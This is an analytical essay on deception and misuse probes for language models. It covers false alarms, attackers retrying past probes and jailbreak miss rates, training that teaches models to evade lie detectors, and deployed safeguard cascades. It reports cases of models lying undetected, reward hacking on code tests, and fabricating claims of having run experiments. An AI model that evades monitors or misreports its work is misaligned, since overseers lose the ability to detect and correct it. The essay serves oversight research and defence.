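A probe may flag a flat-earther's speech written for a novelist, even though the novelist asked for false statements and knows they are false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the model's default beliefs as a lie, even when the model is playing a role, so a probe that does well on their test flags such statements in role-play by design. They chose this definition because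 a false claim can mislead a reader whatever the model's reason for making it. Withholding or regenerating the answer harms writers most because it spoils the text they asked for, whereas a short notice does them little harm.

The falsehood may instead come from a business that builds its product on the model. Suppose a retailer's system prompt tells the model to say that a recalled heater is safe. The system should withhold that answer because it would mislead customers for the retailer's benefit. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on transcripts that include such instructions to lie, so the probes are meant to flag this case. But a business's instructions can also cause false alarms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer from a model told to protect Boeing's reputation, possibly because the role called for a lie.

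Instructed lies may make up most of a probe's correct alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers note that the missed lies were subtle. At those rates, if a service had equal numbers of both kinds of lie and the probe caught 95% of the instructed ones, those would account for 91% to 98% of the correct alarms. An operator should therefore group alarms by system prompt. A thousand alarms from the retailer's prompt are one problem to take up with the retailer, and are little evidence of whether the model lies on its own.

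Some users want an answer that the service prohibits, such as a convincing false claim to publish or help with a cyberattack. A warning doesn't stop them, because they can copy the answer without it. Withholding the answer blocks that attempt but also shows them that they need to try again, so a system that allows unlimited attempts helps them.

Other users raise false alarms deliberately. They might post a screenshot of a warning as proof that the model lies, which is another reason to word warnings cautiously. If the system withholds flagged answers, they can also use false alarms to deny service to other people. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could exploit false positives in safeguards to block legitimate users' requests. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, documents a way to halt services built on Claude by triggering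 refusals. Anthropic had fixed this problem by May 2026.

Deferring is vulnerable too, because reviewers have limited time. In the earlier queueing example, two extra alarms an hour tripled the average time to a decision, and a third would make the queue grow without limit. The operator can prevent this by capping how many cases from one account can wait for review at once.

The user may not have caused the alarm. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's misuse checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. The operator should record which text raised the score before blaming anyone for an alarm.

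### What a visible response reveals

A user who gets a refusal learns that the attempt scored above the threshold, and a user who gets an ordinary answer has reason to think it scored below. A warning reveals just as much and also gives the user the answer. Regenerating or deferring may reveal the alarm through a delay, even without a notice. A numerical score would reveal more than any of these, because the user could see how close each attempt came to the threshold. The system reveals nothing only if it lets the answer pass and logs the alarm.

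Even a user who learns nothing from refusals gains from repeated attempts, because the chance of at least one miss grows with each attempt. Cooney and colleagues found a 73.2% detection rate for the corrected deception probe, which means a miss rate of 26.8%. If misses are independent, five attempts give a 79% chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.732^5). Limiting the user to two attempts still leaves a 46% chance.

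A probe with a stricter threshold can do much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false claims on agents. At a false positive rate of 1% per turn, it missed 81.1% of deceptive tasks, which would give a 96% chance of at least one miss in two attempts. At 2%, it missed 43.2%, and the chance would be 68%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A probe may catch one kind of request every time and miss another every time, so repeating a request may not change the result. A user who learns from each refusal may do better than this calculation predicts. A miss also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, because the model itself may refuse or get the answer wrong. The 79% is therefore mainly a warning that the detection rate per attempt is a poor guide to how well the probe stops a persistent user.

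### Miss rates on hostile requests

The clearest measurements are of misuse probes. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor, on requests designed to get past safeguards. Some requests used known, publicly available jailbreaks, and others were attacks that a language model had rewritten automatically. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the probe and the monitor each missed.

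| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Automatically rewritten attacks | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed about twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash. If attempts were independent, a user who made five would have an 11% chance of getting at least one past the probe at its miss rate for known jailbreaks, and a 94% chance at its miss rate for rewritten attacks. Good results on known jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch new attacks.

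In an earlier version of the test, the attacking model received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded and could try again, but this was not significantly better than a single rewrite. That result covers one automated method, and a patient person might learn more from each refusal.

An operator can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Another probe design missed 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 44% of ordinary requests with very long context and 70% of harmless conversations that resembled attacks. Anthropic made a milder tradeoff with Claude Fable 5.1. It gave the model's cyber safeguards a wider safety margin and acknowledged that they would still block some benign uses.

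A cascade doesn't fully solve the problem, because it doesn't send the larger model harmful requests that score below the probe's lower threshold. The operator can also send the larger model a random sample of those low-scoring requests. If the sample is 5% and Flash catches 79% of the rewritten attacks in it, the chance of catching at least one of 20 such requests from the same account is about 55%. The user can't tell which requests the system sampled.

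None of these rates applies to truthfulness or deception probes, for which few comparable measurements exist. Cooney and colleagues explicitly excluded adversarial pressure on the detector from their study, so their 26.8% miss rate describes a role-play test, not hostile prompts. Half of the lie-inducing prompts in their larger test told the model to maintain its lie if challenged, which makes follow-up questions harder to use, but no one adapted those prompts to defeat a probe.

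The closest result for truthfulness probes comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a linear probe to distinguish factual from false answers, then replayed conversations involving role-play or jailbreaking to Gemma 3 27B. On questions about the conversation's topic, the probe then rated false answers as more factual than true ones. On general science questions, it remained roughly as accurate as before.

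This study measured how the ranking changed, not how many false answers would fail to trigger an alarm. But the results suggest that a user could unintentionally disable a truthfulness probe on one subject, and that testing the probe on general knowledge during the conversation wouldn't reveal the fault. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly presented as a science-fiction story. When a long role-play precedes an important claim, the system should score the claim again in a fresh conversation or check it against a source.

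### Making retries less useful

The operator can count alarms per account as well as judge each answer. Suppose the system looks more closely at any account with three alarms in 20 answers. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, about one honest user in 1,000 would reach that number by chance. A user who tried five times to get a false answer would reach it 88% of the time if the probe detected 73.2% of falsehoods.

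But an honest user's alarms are not independent. If a novelist's fiction raised a false alarm 20% of the time, the same rule would flag the novelist in 79% of sets of 20 answers. The system should therefore not count alarms that a second check has cleared or that obvious fiction explains. When judging the user's intent, it should also count several versions of one question as a single incident, even though each version uses up a retry.

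Counting alarms is also too slow to prevent the first miss. At a 26.8% miss rate, a user has a 61% chance of getting at least one bad answer past the probe in three attempts. The third alarm is still useful because it gives the operator a reason to review the answers that passed.

The consequences can increase gradually. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes how YouTube and Facebook first warn an account and then temporarily restrict it. YouTube removes a channel only after three strikes in 90 days. A model provider could similarly start with slower answers or extra checks, and let old alarms expire. It should not suspend an account based on a deception probe alone when only 7% of that probe's alarms are correct.

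Limiting attempts protects any system whose rules a user could learn by asking many questions. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) examines a service that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The service caps how many sequences a customer can submit in 24 hours, and two of its components keep separate counts. But its developers describe their main defence against mass querying as auditing, which can lead to the customer losing access.

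People can get around per-account limits by opening more accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each. This campaign aimed to copy the model, not to avoid a truthfulness probe, but it shows why an operator also has to look for similar requests across accounts.

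Delaying every request from an account can hide which one caused the alarm. OpenAI runs additional checks on some requests about cybersecurity and biology. After many potentially risky requests, it may temporarily run them on every request from the account, whatever the subject. But an honest security researcher then also waits longer for help with unrelated work. In OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for an earlier model, the company said it planned to move most checks from accounts to individual requests.

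Varying the threshold slightly between requests also makes each refusal less informative. But a persistent user can still learn from the overall pattern, and an honest user may see the same question answered once and refused the next time. Varying the threshold is a poor choice for medical or legal questions, where consistency matters.

Another option is to make each attempt more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that its safeguards block before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It limits these charges to biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models, where its false positive rates are lowest. Charging for alarms from a deception probe with 7% precision would be hard to defend, because 93% of the charges would be for honest answers.

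### What honest users lose

Hiding a probe's flags from users makes the probe harder to study, but it also keeps honest users from correcting a mistake. A user who sees that a check flagged an answer can supply a source, explain that the text is fiction or complain. If the system gives a worse answer without notice, the user may rely on it.

Anthropic faced this choice in June 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the new model secretly gave less effective help when safeguards detected work on frontier AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers, including some who usually side with the company on safety, objected strongly, and Anthropic agreed within about a day to make the safeguards visible.

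*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of the trade-off between visible and invisible safeguards. Users can test visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic still concluded that hiding the safeguards had been wrong, and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Openness could therefore lead to more honest users having their requests flagged by mistake.

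Disclosure can also be partial. The Decoder reported that in September 2025, OpenAI tested a system that moved emotional ChatGPT conversations to a stricter model without notifying users. ChatGPT would name the model if asked, but this helps only users who already suspect a change.

Secretly changing an answer is much harder to justify than secretly logging a score. Logging raises privacy questions but leaves the answer intact. A system that secretly weakens an answer responds to a suspected falsehood by misleading the user about the answer's quality. An operator can reasonably keep the threshold, the random samples and the alarm counts private, but it should tell users whenever it withholds, replaces or deliberately weakens an answer.

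The operator should also publicly disclose that silent checks exist, what they record and how users can contest the consequences. OpenAI's help page states that a safety notice doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules, and it lists what to send to support when the system repeatedly blocks legitimate work. However, feedback on a single response doesn't immediately lift the extra checks on an account. A deception probe's alarms are mostly wrong when lies are rare, so a successful appeal should also remove the alarm from the account's count.

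## Keeping alarms from training the model to evade the probe

A probe can stop working even if no user tries to evade it. When its alarms influence how a developer trains the next version of a model, the number of alarms may fall because the model has become more truthful, or only because the training has replaced falsehoods that the probe detects with others that it misses.

### How alarms reach training

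A developer who trains a new version on past conversations has an obvious reason to remove the flagged answers first. In the earlier example of a million answers, of which 20% contain an error, the probe flags 146,400 wrong answers and 8,000 correct ones. Removing them leaves 845,600 answers, of which 53,600 (6.3%) are wrong. The data is much better, but the probe missed every error left in it. If the new version reproduces this data exactly and the probe keeps missing the same kinds of error, the error rate falls by about two-thirds while the alarms fall almost to zero. An operator who watches only the alarms will then think the errors have nearly disappeared.

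Training on regenerated answers can also teach the model to evade the probe. A developer can save each flagged answer as a bad example and its replacement as a good one, and many training methods need pairs like these. But resampling until the probe stops flagging the answer selects for errors that the probe misses, and training on the results makes the model more likely to produce those errors on the first attempt.

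The probe can still influence training when humans review its alarms. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that giving labellers a probe-based alarm amounts to building the probe into the labelling. Labellers look more closely at the answers the alarm flags, so an undetected lie keeps whatever rating it got by being persuasive.

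A developer can also train several versions without using the probe and release one that raises few alarms. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is much safer than training on the alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate versions have the goals their developers intended, and that 90% of those pass a test while 90% of the rest fail it. Nine good versions and nine bad ones pass, so a passing version has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, and a small change is enough to make a bad version pass, the chance may stay near 10%.

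The advantage shrinks if good versions are very rare or the test is weak. If one version in 100 is good, and good versions are only twice as likely as bad ones to pass, then passing the test raises the chance that a version is good from 1% to about 2%. Trying more candidates also helps little if they share the same faults. A developer who builds each new candidate on the last winner is no longer drawing at random, so the selection begins to resemble training.

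Developers have already accidentally put this kind of pressure on one monitoring signal, the model's written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can unintentionally put pressure in many ways on properties they meant to hold back for assessing risk. OpenAI also accidentally let some of its training graders see the reasoning. It found no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and a measure of how well the reasoning supports monitoring stayed fairly constant. For comparison, it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant but not GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers OpenAI's findings moderately strong evidence that the damage was not large.

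### When honesty pays

A simple model shows what a training penalty has to achieve. Let g be what a lie gains over an honest answer, for example because raters prefer it, and let λ be the penalty for an alarm. With detection rate t and false positive rate f, the expected rewards are:

lying = g − λt

honesty = −λf

Honesty has the higher reward when:

λ(t − f) > g

At the earlier rates of t = 73.2% and f = 1%, and with λ = 1, lying raises expected reward only if g exceeds 0.72. If the model's lies become harder to detect and t falls to 10%, the penalty has to be more than 11 times the gain to deter lying. At 2% it has to be more than 100 times the gain, and once t equals f, no penalty is large enough. A very large penalty also discourages honest answers on any subject where the probe often raises false alarms.

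The average detection rate can be misleading because a probe may catch some kinds of lie far more often than others. Suppose it catches 95% of one kind and 5% of another, λ is 3, g is 1, and false alarms are negligible. With equal numbers of each kind, the probe catches half of all lies and the average lie earns −0.5, so honesty seems to be the better strategy. But lies of the second kind earn 0.85 on average, so training that tries out different answers and reinforces the successful ones can teach the model to tell them.

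### What happened when lying paid

Cundy and Gleave created these incentives deliberately. Their dataset contains about 65,000 examples, each with facts in the system prompt, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and when the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer is no.

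The researchers used 5% of the examples to train and calibrate a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, then used the probe to help label most of the rest. A truthful answer had a reward of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. They drew each label at random, with this chance of preferring the lie:

P(prefer the lie) = e^(lie's reward) / (e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward))

That works out at 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one, although the paper gives the second figure as 5%. False alarms did not count against honest answers, because a careful labeller reviewed every alarm.

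They compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the pairs of answers already in the dataset. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight new answers to each question, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table shows three of the resulting models, each tested on 100 questions. The average reward is calculated assuming that the model's lies are as easy to detect as those in the dataset.

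| Training method | Detection rate during labelling | Average reward for a lie | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The original model lied in about 22% of its answers. In all three cases, a truthful answer earned a reward of 1, more than the average lie. The model in the second row still lied because its lies evaded the detector more often than average, with almost all of them scoring below the alarm threshold. With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 70% to 75%. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The researchers attribute the difference to exploration, since DPO gives the model no feedback on which of its own answers would get past the detector.

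Regularisation also mattered. GRPO subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

objective = reward − β · KL divergence

Roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when the detection rate was about 68% and β was below 0.05. As β increased, the share of lies fell towards zero. At a detection rate of 91%, β made much less difference. This protection depends on the reference model being mostly honest, because the penalty keeps the new model's behavior close to the reference model's.

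A better reward model led to more lying. When the researchers trained one on the exact rewards, the share of lies was about 25% at a detection rate of 88% and about 90% at a rate of 70%. A detector accurate enough for today's training may therefore be too weak for a more capable system.

Unreviewed alarms are a riskier training signal than reviewed ones. In a preliminary test, the researchers penalised every alarm without review, which saved 48,600 careful labels in a typical case. But lying increased again at detection rates above 90%, where false alarms were common, possibly because penalties on honest answers revealed more about the detector.

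Developers have a financial reason to use detectors like this. In one of the paper's calculations, a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies and the budget covers about 18,000 careful labels. If people check answers at random, the average reward for a lie is about 1.5, which is higher than for a truthful answer. The reward for a lie falls to −0.4 if people check answers selected by a detector that catches 80% of lies, provided that the model doesn't learn to evade it.

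These results come from one dataset, simulated labellers and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the 70% to 75% figure is not a safe limit for other systems. But they show that the same probe can make a model more honest or less honest, depending on how the developer trains with it.

### Evasion in the wording and in the activations

A model can evade a probe by changing what it writes or by changing how it represents the same text. In most of Cundy and Gleave's measurements, the detector read the original model's activations, so the trained model could lower its score only by changing its wording. Many of its lies still scored well above truthful answers, and a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

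Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI examined both kinds of evasion in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They used programming tasks in which a model can earn its reward by writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. When the researchers penalised models with a deception probe, some stayed honest. Others kept cheating, and either they worded their answers so that the probe didn't flag them or their activations changed until the probe no longer recognised the deception.

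The activations changed during reinforcement learning whether or not the researchers applied a probe penalty. The penalty itself encouraged only the evasive wording, which is what the mathematics of this kind of training predicts. For each answer, the update is proportional to:

reward · ∇ log P(answer)

The update treats the reward as a fixed number, so it makes rewarded answers more likely but has no term for changing the activations to lower the same answer's probe score. Models stayed honest when both the probe penalty and the regularisation were strong enough. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes FAR.AI's findings as a surprising lack of optimisation against probes. It adds that models seem to need their existing representations, so suppressing them tends to reduce ability.

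The pressure to evade the probe is more direct when the developer differentiates through it, so that training calculates how to change the activations to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with probes for harmful answers. With fixed probes, the training loss fell to zero while the models remained harmful. When the researchers kept refitting the probes as the models changed, harmful answers became much rarer, but many of the new answers were garbled or missed the point.

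The results for honesty were cleaner. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against continually updated deception probes and tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several, and its answers stayed coherent. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they used the same benchmark to choose which stage of training to report. A new linear probe trained afterwards separated honest from dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before. That test used labelled examples like those in the probe's training data, so it doesn't show how well a new probe would detect the lies the trained model still tells.

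Training a model can damage a probe even when the training uses no probe. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a small model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then used DPO to favour the least toxic reply, as judged by either a text classifier or probes. They then tested probes that had not been used in the training and new probes trained on the finished model. Before the DPO training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

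| Judge used in training | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probes worked worst on the model trained with the text classifier. The researchers suggest that training on replies chosen by probe score favors keeping the features that the probe reads. They ran each version only once, on a 1-billion-parameter model, and describe the results as noisy. Toxicity is also visible in the text, unlike many lies. Even so, an operator can't assume that keeping a probe's alarms out of the training data will keep the probe reliable.

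Training a model to be easier to probe can backfire too. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes a small experiment that trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its role-play lies easier for a probe to detect. The probe improved on new role-play examples but became worse at detecting other kinds of deception.

### Rewarding corrections

Prasad and colleagues used probes as rewards in the system that reduced invented claims by 58%, and found no sign of evasion. The reward multiplied the probe's score for each correction or retraction by ratings for clarity and relevance, so an unreadable answer received a low reward even if its probe score was good.

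The researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the text written by the model in training, so that model couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. After 360 training steps, they used the same probes on the trained model's activations to choose the best of 32 proposed corrections. This worked as well as using the frozen copy's activations, though the comparison covers only one training run. When the system inserted no corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply learned to say less.

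The researchers never based the model's reward on the probes that detect invented claims. After training, those probes still caught more than half of the model's invented claims, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the probes had become less accurate.

The contrast with Cundy and Gleave's results is probably due in large part to g. This reward did not favour invented claims, whereas their labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth. Most of the reduction also came from corrections made while the model was answering, so this was a mild test of how training affects a probe. Prasad and colleagues accept that evasion might appear with further training. Cost was also a strong reason for them to use probes. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 with probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with a large language model and web search.

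### Whether to train on the signal

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz proposes that developers train only on a model's output, and never on a technique they use to find out how the model produced it. Training on that technique leads the model to hide what the technique reveals, so the developer can no longer detect misbehaviour when detection matters most.

A simple probability argument supports the rule. Suppose a training process has a 60% chance of producing an honest model, a 30% chance of producing a liar that a monitor can detect, and a 10% chance of producing a liar that it misses. If training against the monitor rules out every detectable liar and changes nothing else, the chance of an honest model rises to 86% and the chance of an undetectable liar rises to 14%. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses this kind of argument and concludes that,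 on these assumptions, developers should almost never train against the monitor. But it then adds a term for the possibility that the penalty makes honest some models that would otherwise have lied. The experiments with continually updated probes suggest this can happen.

Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that whether internal signals are worse than others is an empirical question. Training tends to follow the easiest path, so if honesty is almost as rewarding as lying, a probe only has to make evasion harder than honesty. Nanda also doubts that probes are reliable enough yet to serve as a final test of a model, which weakens the case for keeping them all out of training.

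Some commenters on Nanda's essay object to where this places the burden of proof. They argue that if bad behaviour seems to disappear after training on activations, the obvious possibility is that it persists but no longer shows in the activations, and a developer needs an independent detector to rule that out. They expect companies to adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone else proves that it causes evasion.

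Researchers also disagree about refitting probes during training. Nanda expects refitting to make the training more effective but worries that it will eventually produce models that no probe can read, because it penalises every readable sign of the behaviour. The experiments with Qwen3-14B support that expectation, and probes could still read the model afterwards, but the experiments involved only one fairly short round of training. A developer who repeats the process with every new version puts much more pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes.

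*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) agrees with Mowshowitz about language models as developers now train them. It also explains how evasion can begin when training doesn't differentiate through the probe. If a model happens to produce a lie that raises no alarm, the reward reinforces that lie, even though nothing pushed the model to invent it.

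The argument for training on probe signals is much stronger for factual errors than for lies. An operator can check a model's answers against a source to see whether training reduced its factual errors, even if training also made the probe unreliable. But the probe may be the only evidence that a model is lying, so if training makes it unreliable, the operator may be unable to detect lies. A developer should therefore keep deception probes out of training unless it can measure lying independently, but can use truthfulness probes more freely.

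### Separating training from monitoring

The simplest protection is to choose training data without looking at probe scores. A developer can check a random sample of answers against sources and train only on the results. If that finds too few errors, the developer can check all the flagged answers and a random 5% of the unflagged ones, and give each unflagged answer in the sample 20 times the weight of a flagged one in training. In the earlier example, the unflagged sample would contain about 2,680 errors, which would count as much as the 53,600 errors that the probe missed. The training then discourages flagged and unflagged errors in proportion to how common they are. Large weights make training less stable, so the developer may prefer a larger sample with smaller weights.

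A developer who does train on a probe should meet the conditions Cundy and Gleave recommend: a detection rate above 90% on relevant data, a training method that limits exploration (such as DPO), strong regularisation towards an honest model, and extra monitoring that the training doesn't use. In reinforcement learning, running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model removes one way to evade it.

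The monitoring probe and the training probe should be built from different examples, and preferably have different designs or read different layers, because similar probes may fail together. The team that trains the model shouldn't see the monitoring probe's scores during development. If alarms from the training probe fall by 80% and those from the monitoring probe by only 20%, the model has probably learned to evade the training probe. If both fall by 80%, the model may be more honest or may be evading both probes, and only a test with independent labels can distinguish these cases.

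A held-out probe can also add information about a finished model. In the example of 100 candidate versions, half of those that passed the test were bad. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent, 90% of the versions that passed both would be good. But whenever a developer rejects a version because of the held-out probe and tries again, the probe becomes part of the selection process. The developer should count these attempts and keep another test for the final decision. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* likewise treats choosing which signals to hold back as a decision about how well the developer can measure alignment later.

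After every update, the developer should recalibrate the probe and have the new version write fresh answers, because old transcripts can't show that a model has begun to lie in a different way. The developer can put known facts in the system prompt, as in Cundy and Gleave's dataset, so that a checker can identify a lie without the probe. A test with 200 lies from each version would catch a fall in the detection rate from 73% to 60% about four times in five. The developer should also train a new probe on the updated model, since comparing the two probes helps to explain a failure.

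| Independent test of lying | Old probe | New probe | What probably happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much less lying | Works | Works | The model became more honest | Keep both probes under test |
| No improvement | Fails | Works | The activations or the wording changed | Replace the probe and reconsider the training |
| No improvement | Fails | Fails | The lies are harder to read from activations | Return to the previous version |

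Keeping alarms out of training requires a record of where they were used. The system should mark every stored answer that a probe caused someone to remove, replace, rank or review, and record the probe's version. The mark has to stay with the answer when a team copies it into another dataset, summarises it, or sends it to the company that develops the model. Before each training run, software can then count the marked examples and stop the run if any were marked because of a probe reserved for monitoring. The record should also list every model version and system prompt that someone chose partly because it raised fewer alarms, since those choices leave no trace in the training data.

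## What developers run today and what has been proposed

Developers have published far more about probes for misuse than about probes for false answers. Google and Anthropic describe probes that screen live traffic for requests for help with attacks or weapons. Anthropic also describes reading a model's activations before release to assess its honesty, and outside researchers have proposed doing this during deployment.

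### Google's probes in Gemini

Google runs misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested read only the request, so they can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. The system can then apply a safeguard instead of continuing, but the researchers don't specify whether Gemini refuses, warns or consults a larger model. They measured the probes' error rates on test sets, not live traffic.

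Long inputs were the main obstacle. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a linear probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks in very long inputs. The selected design, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten tokens, missed 3%. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Length is also a problem for an operator looking for one false claim in a long report.

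### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's earlier system for blocking weapons requests checked the user's request and Claude's answer separately, and attackers exploited the separation. For example, they told Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless when checked without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request. This halved the rate of serious successful attacks but took 50% more compute, so the researchers looked for a first stage that needed less compute.

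In the final system, a linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Both scores are raw totals, before the sigmoid. If the system refuses when the final score is above 0, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 give a final score of −0.15, so the exchange passes. With a classifier score of −3, the final score is 0.30 and the system refuses. The classifier score therefore has to be strongly negative to clear an exchange with a high probe score.

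The researchers tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. Refusing every exchange the probe flagged would have made the system unusable.

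The table compares the four designs the researchers tested. An attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Compute (earlier system = 100) | Serious attacks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
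| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

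The gain in robustness is less certain. One serious attack in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to show that the final design is harder to break than the exchange classifier. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments to testers between rounds. Still, in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

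The final system would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the first version of these classifiers. Compared with the newer version in the table's first row, the drop is about 32%, and both of the intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refused queries were harmful, so the precision of the refusals is unknown.

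### Switching to another model

Anthropic has since built a similar safeguard against cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then uses the probe's verdict to help decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, the user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

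Switching models works against misuse because the older model is less capable. Fable 5.1's safeguards triggered consistently on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so an attacker gets little more than Opus 4.8 could already provide. But the older models are also less well aligned, so switching made some measures of good behaviour slightly worse when Anthropic tested the whole system.

Switching to an older model would often make things worse when the suspected problem is a factual error. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, scored higher on a test of factual knowledge than every other Claude model except Mythos 5, so an older model would be more likely to get the answer wrong. Switching makes more sense for a suspected lie, if the operator has better reasons to trust the second model and that model can do the task.

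### Honesty checks before release

Anthropic's main honesty tests for Mythos 5.1 measure only behaviour. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. For example, when a system prompt pushed it to write that the moon landing was faked, it identified the claim as false in its written reasoning but complied because it judged the request to be low-harm. A deception probe should flag such a case, but MASK can detect the lie without one by comparing the model's answer under pressure with its answer without pressure.

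Anthropic also examined the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at a token into a written description. A Claude-based investigator used it to review transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, that behavioural monitoring had flagged. The investigator looked for places where the internal state differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

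One group was "fabrication awareness". In a coding session with no way to run code, the model wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. At those words, the translated activations described the model as making up a story about an experiment it had never run. This is very close to a probe contradicting an answer, but the investigator found it during a review before release, so there was no user to warn. Anthropic did not consider these findings signs of significant misalignment.

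The translations may also be wrong, and Anthropic gives no false positive rate for them. A simpler check would have been enough in this case, because the model had no tool for running code, so its claim to have run a simulation had to be false.

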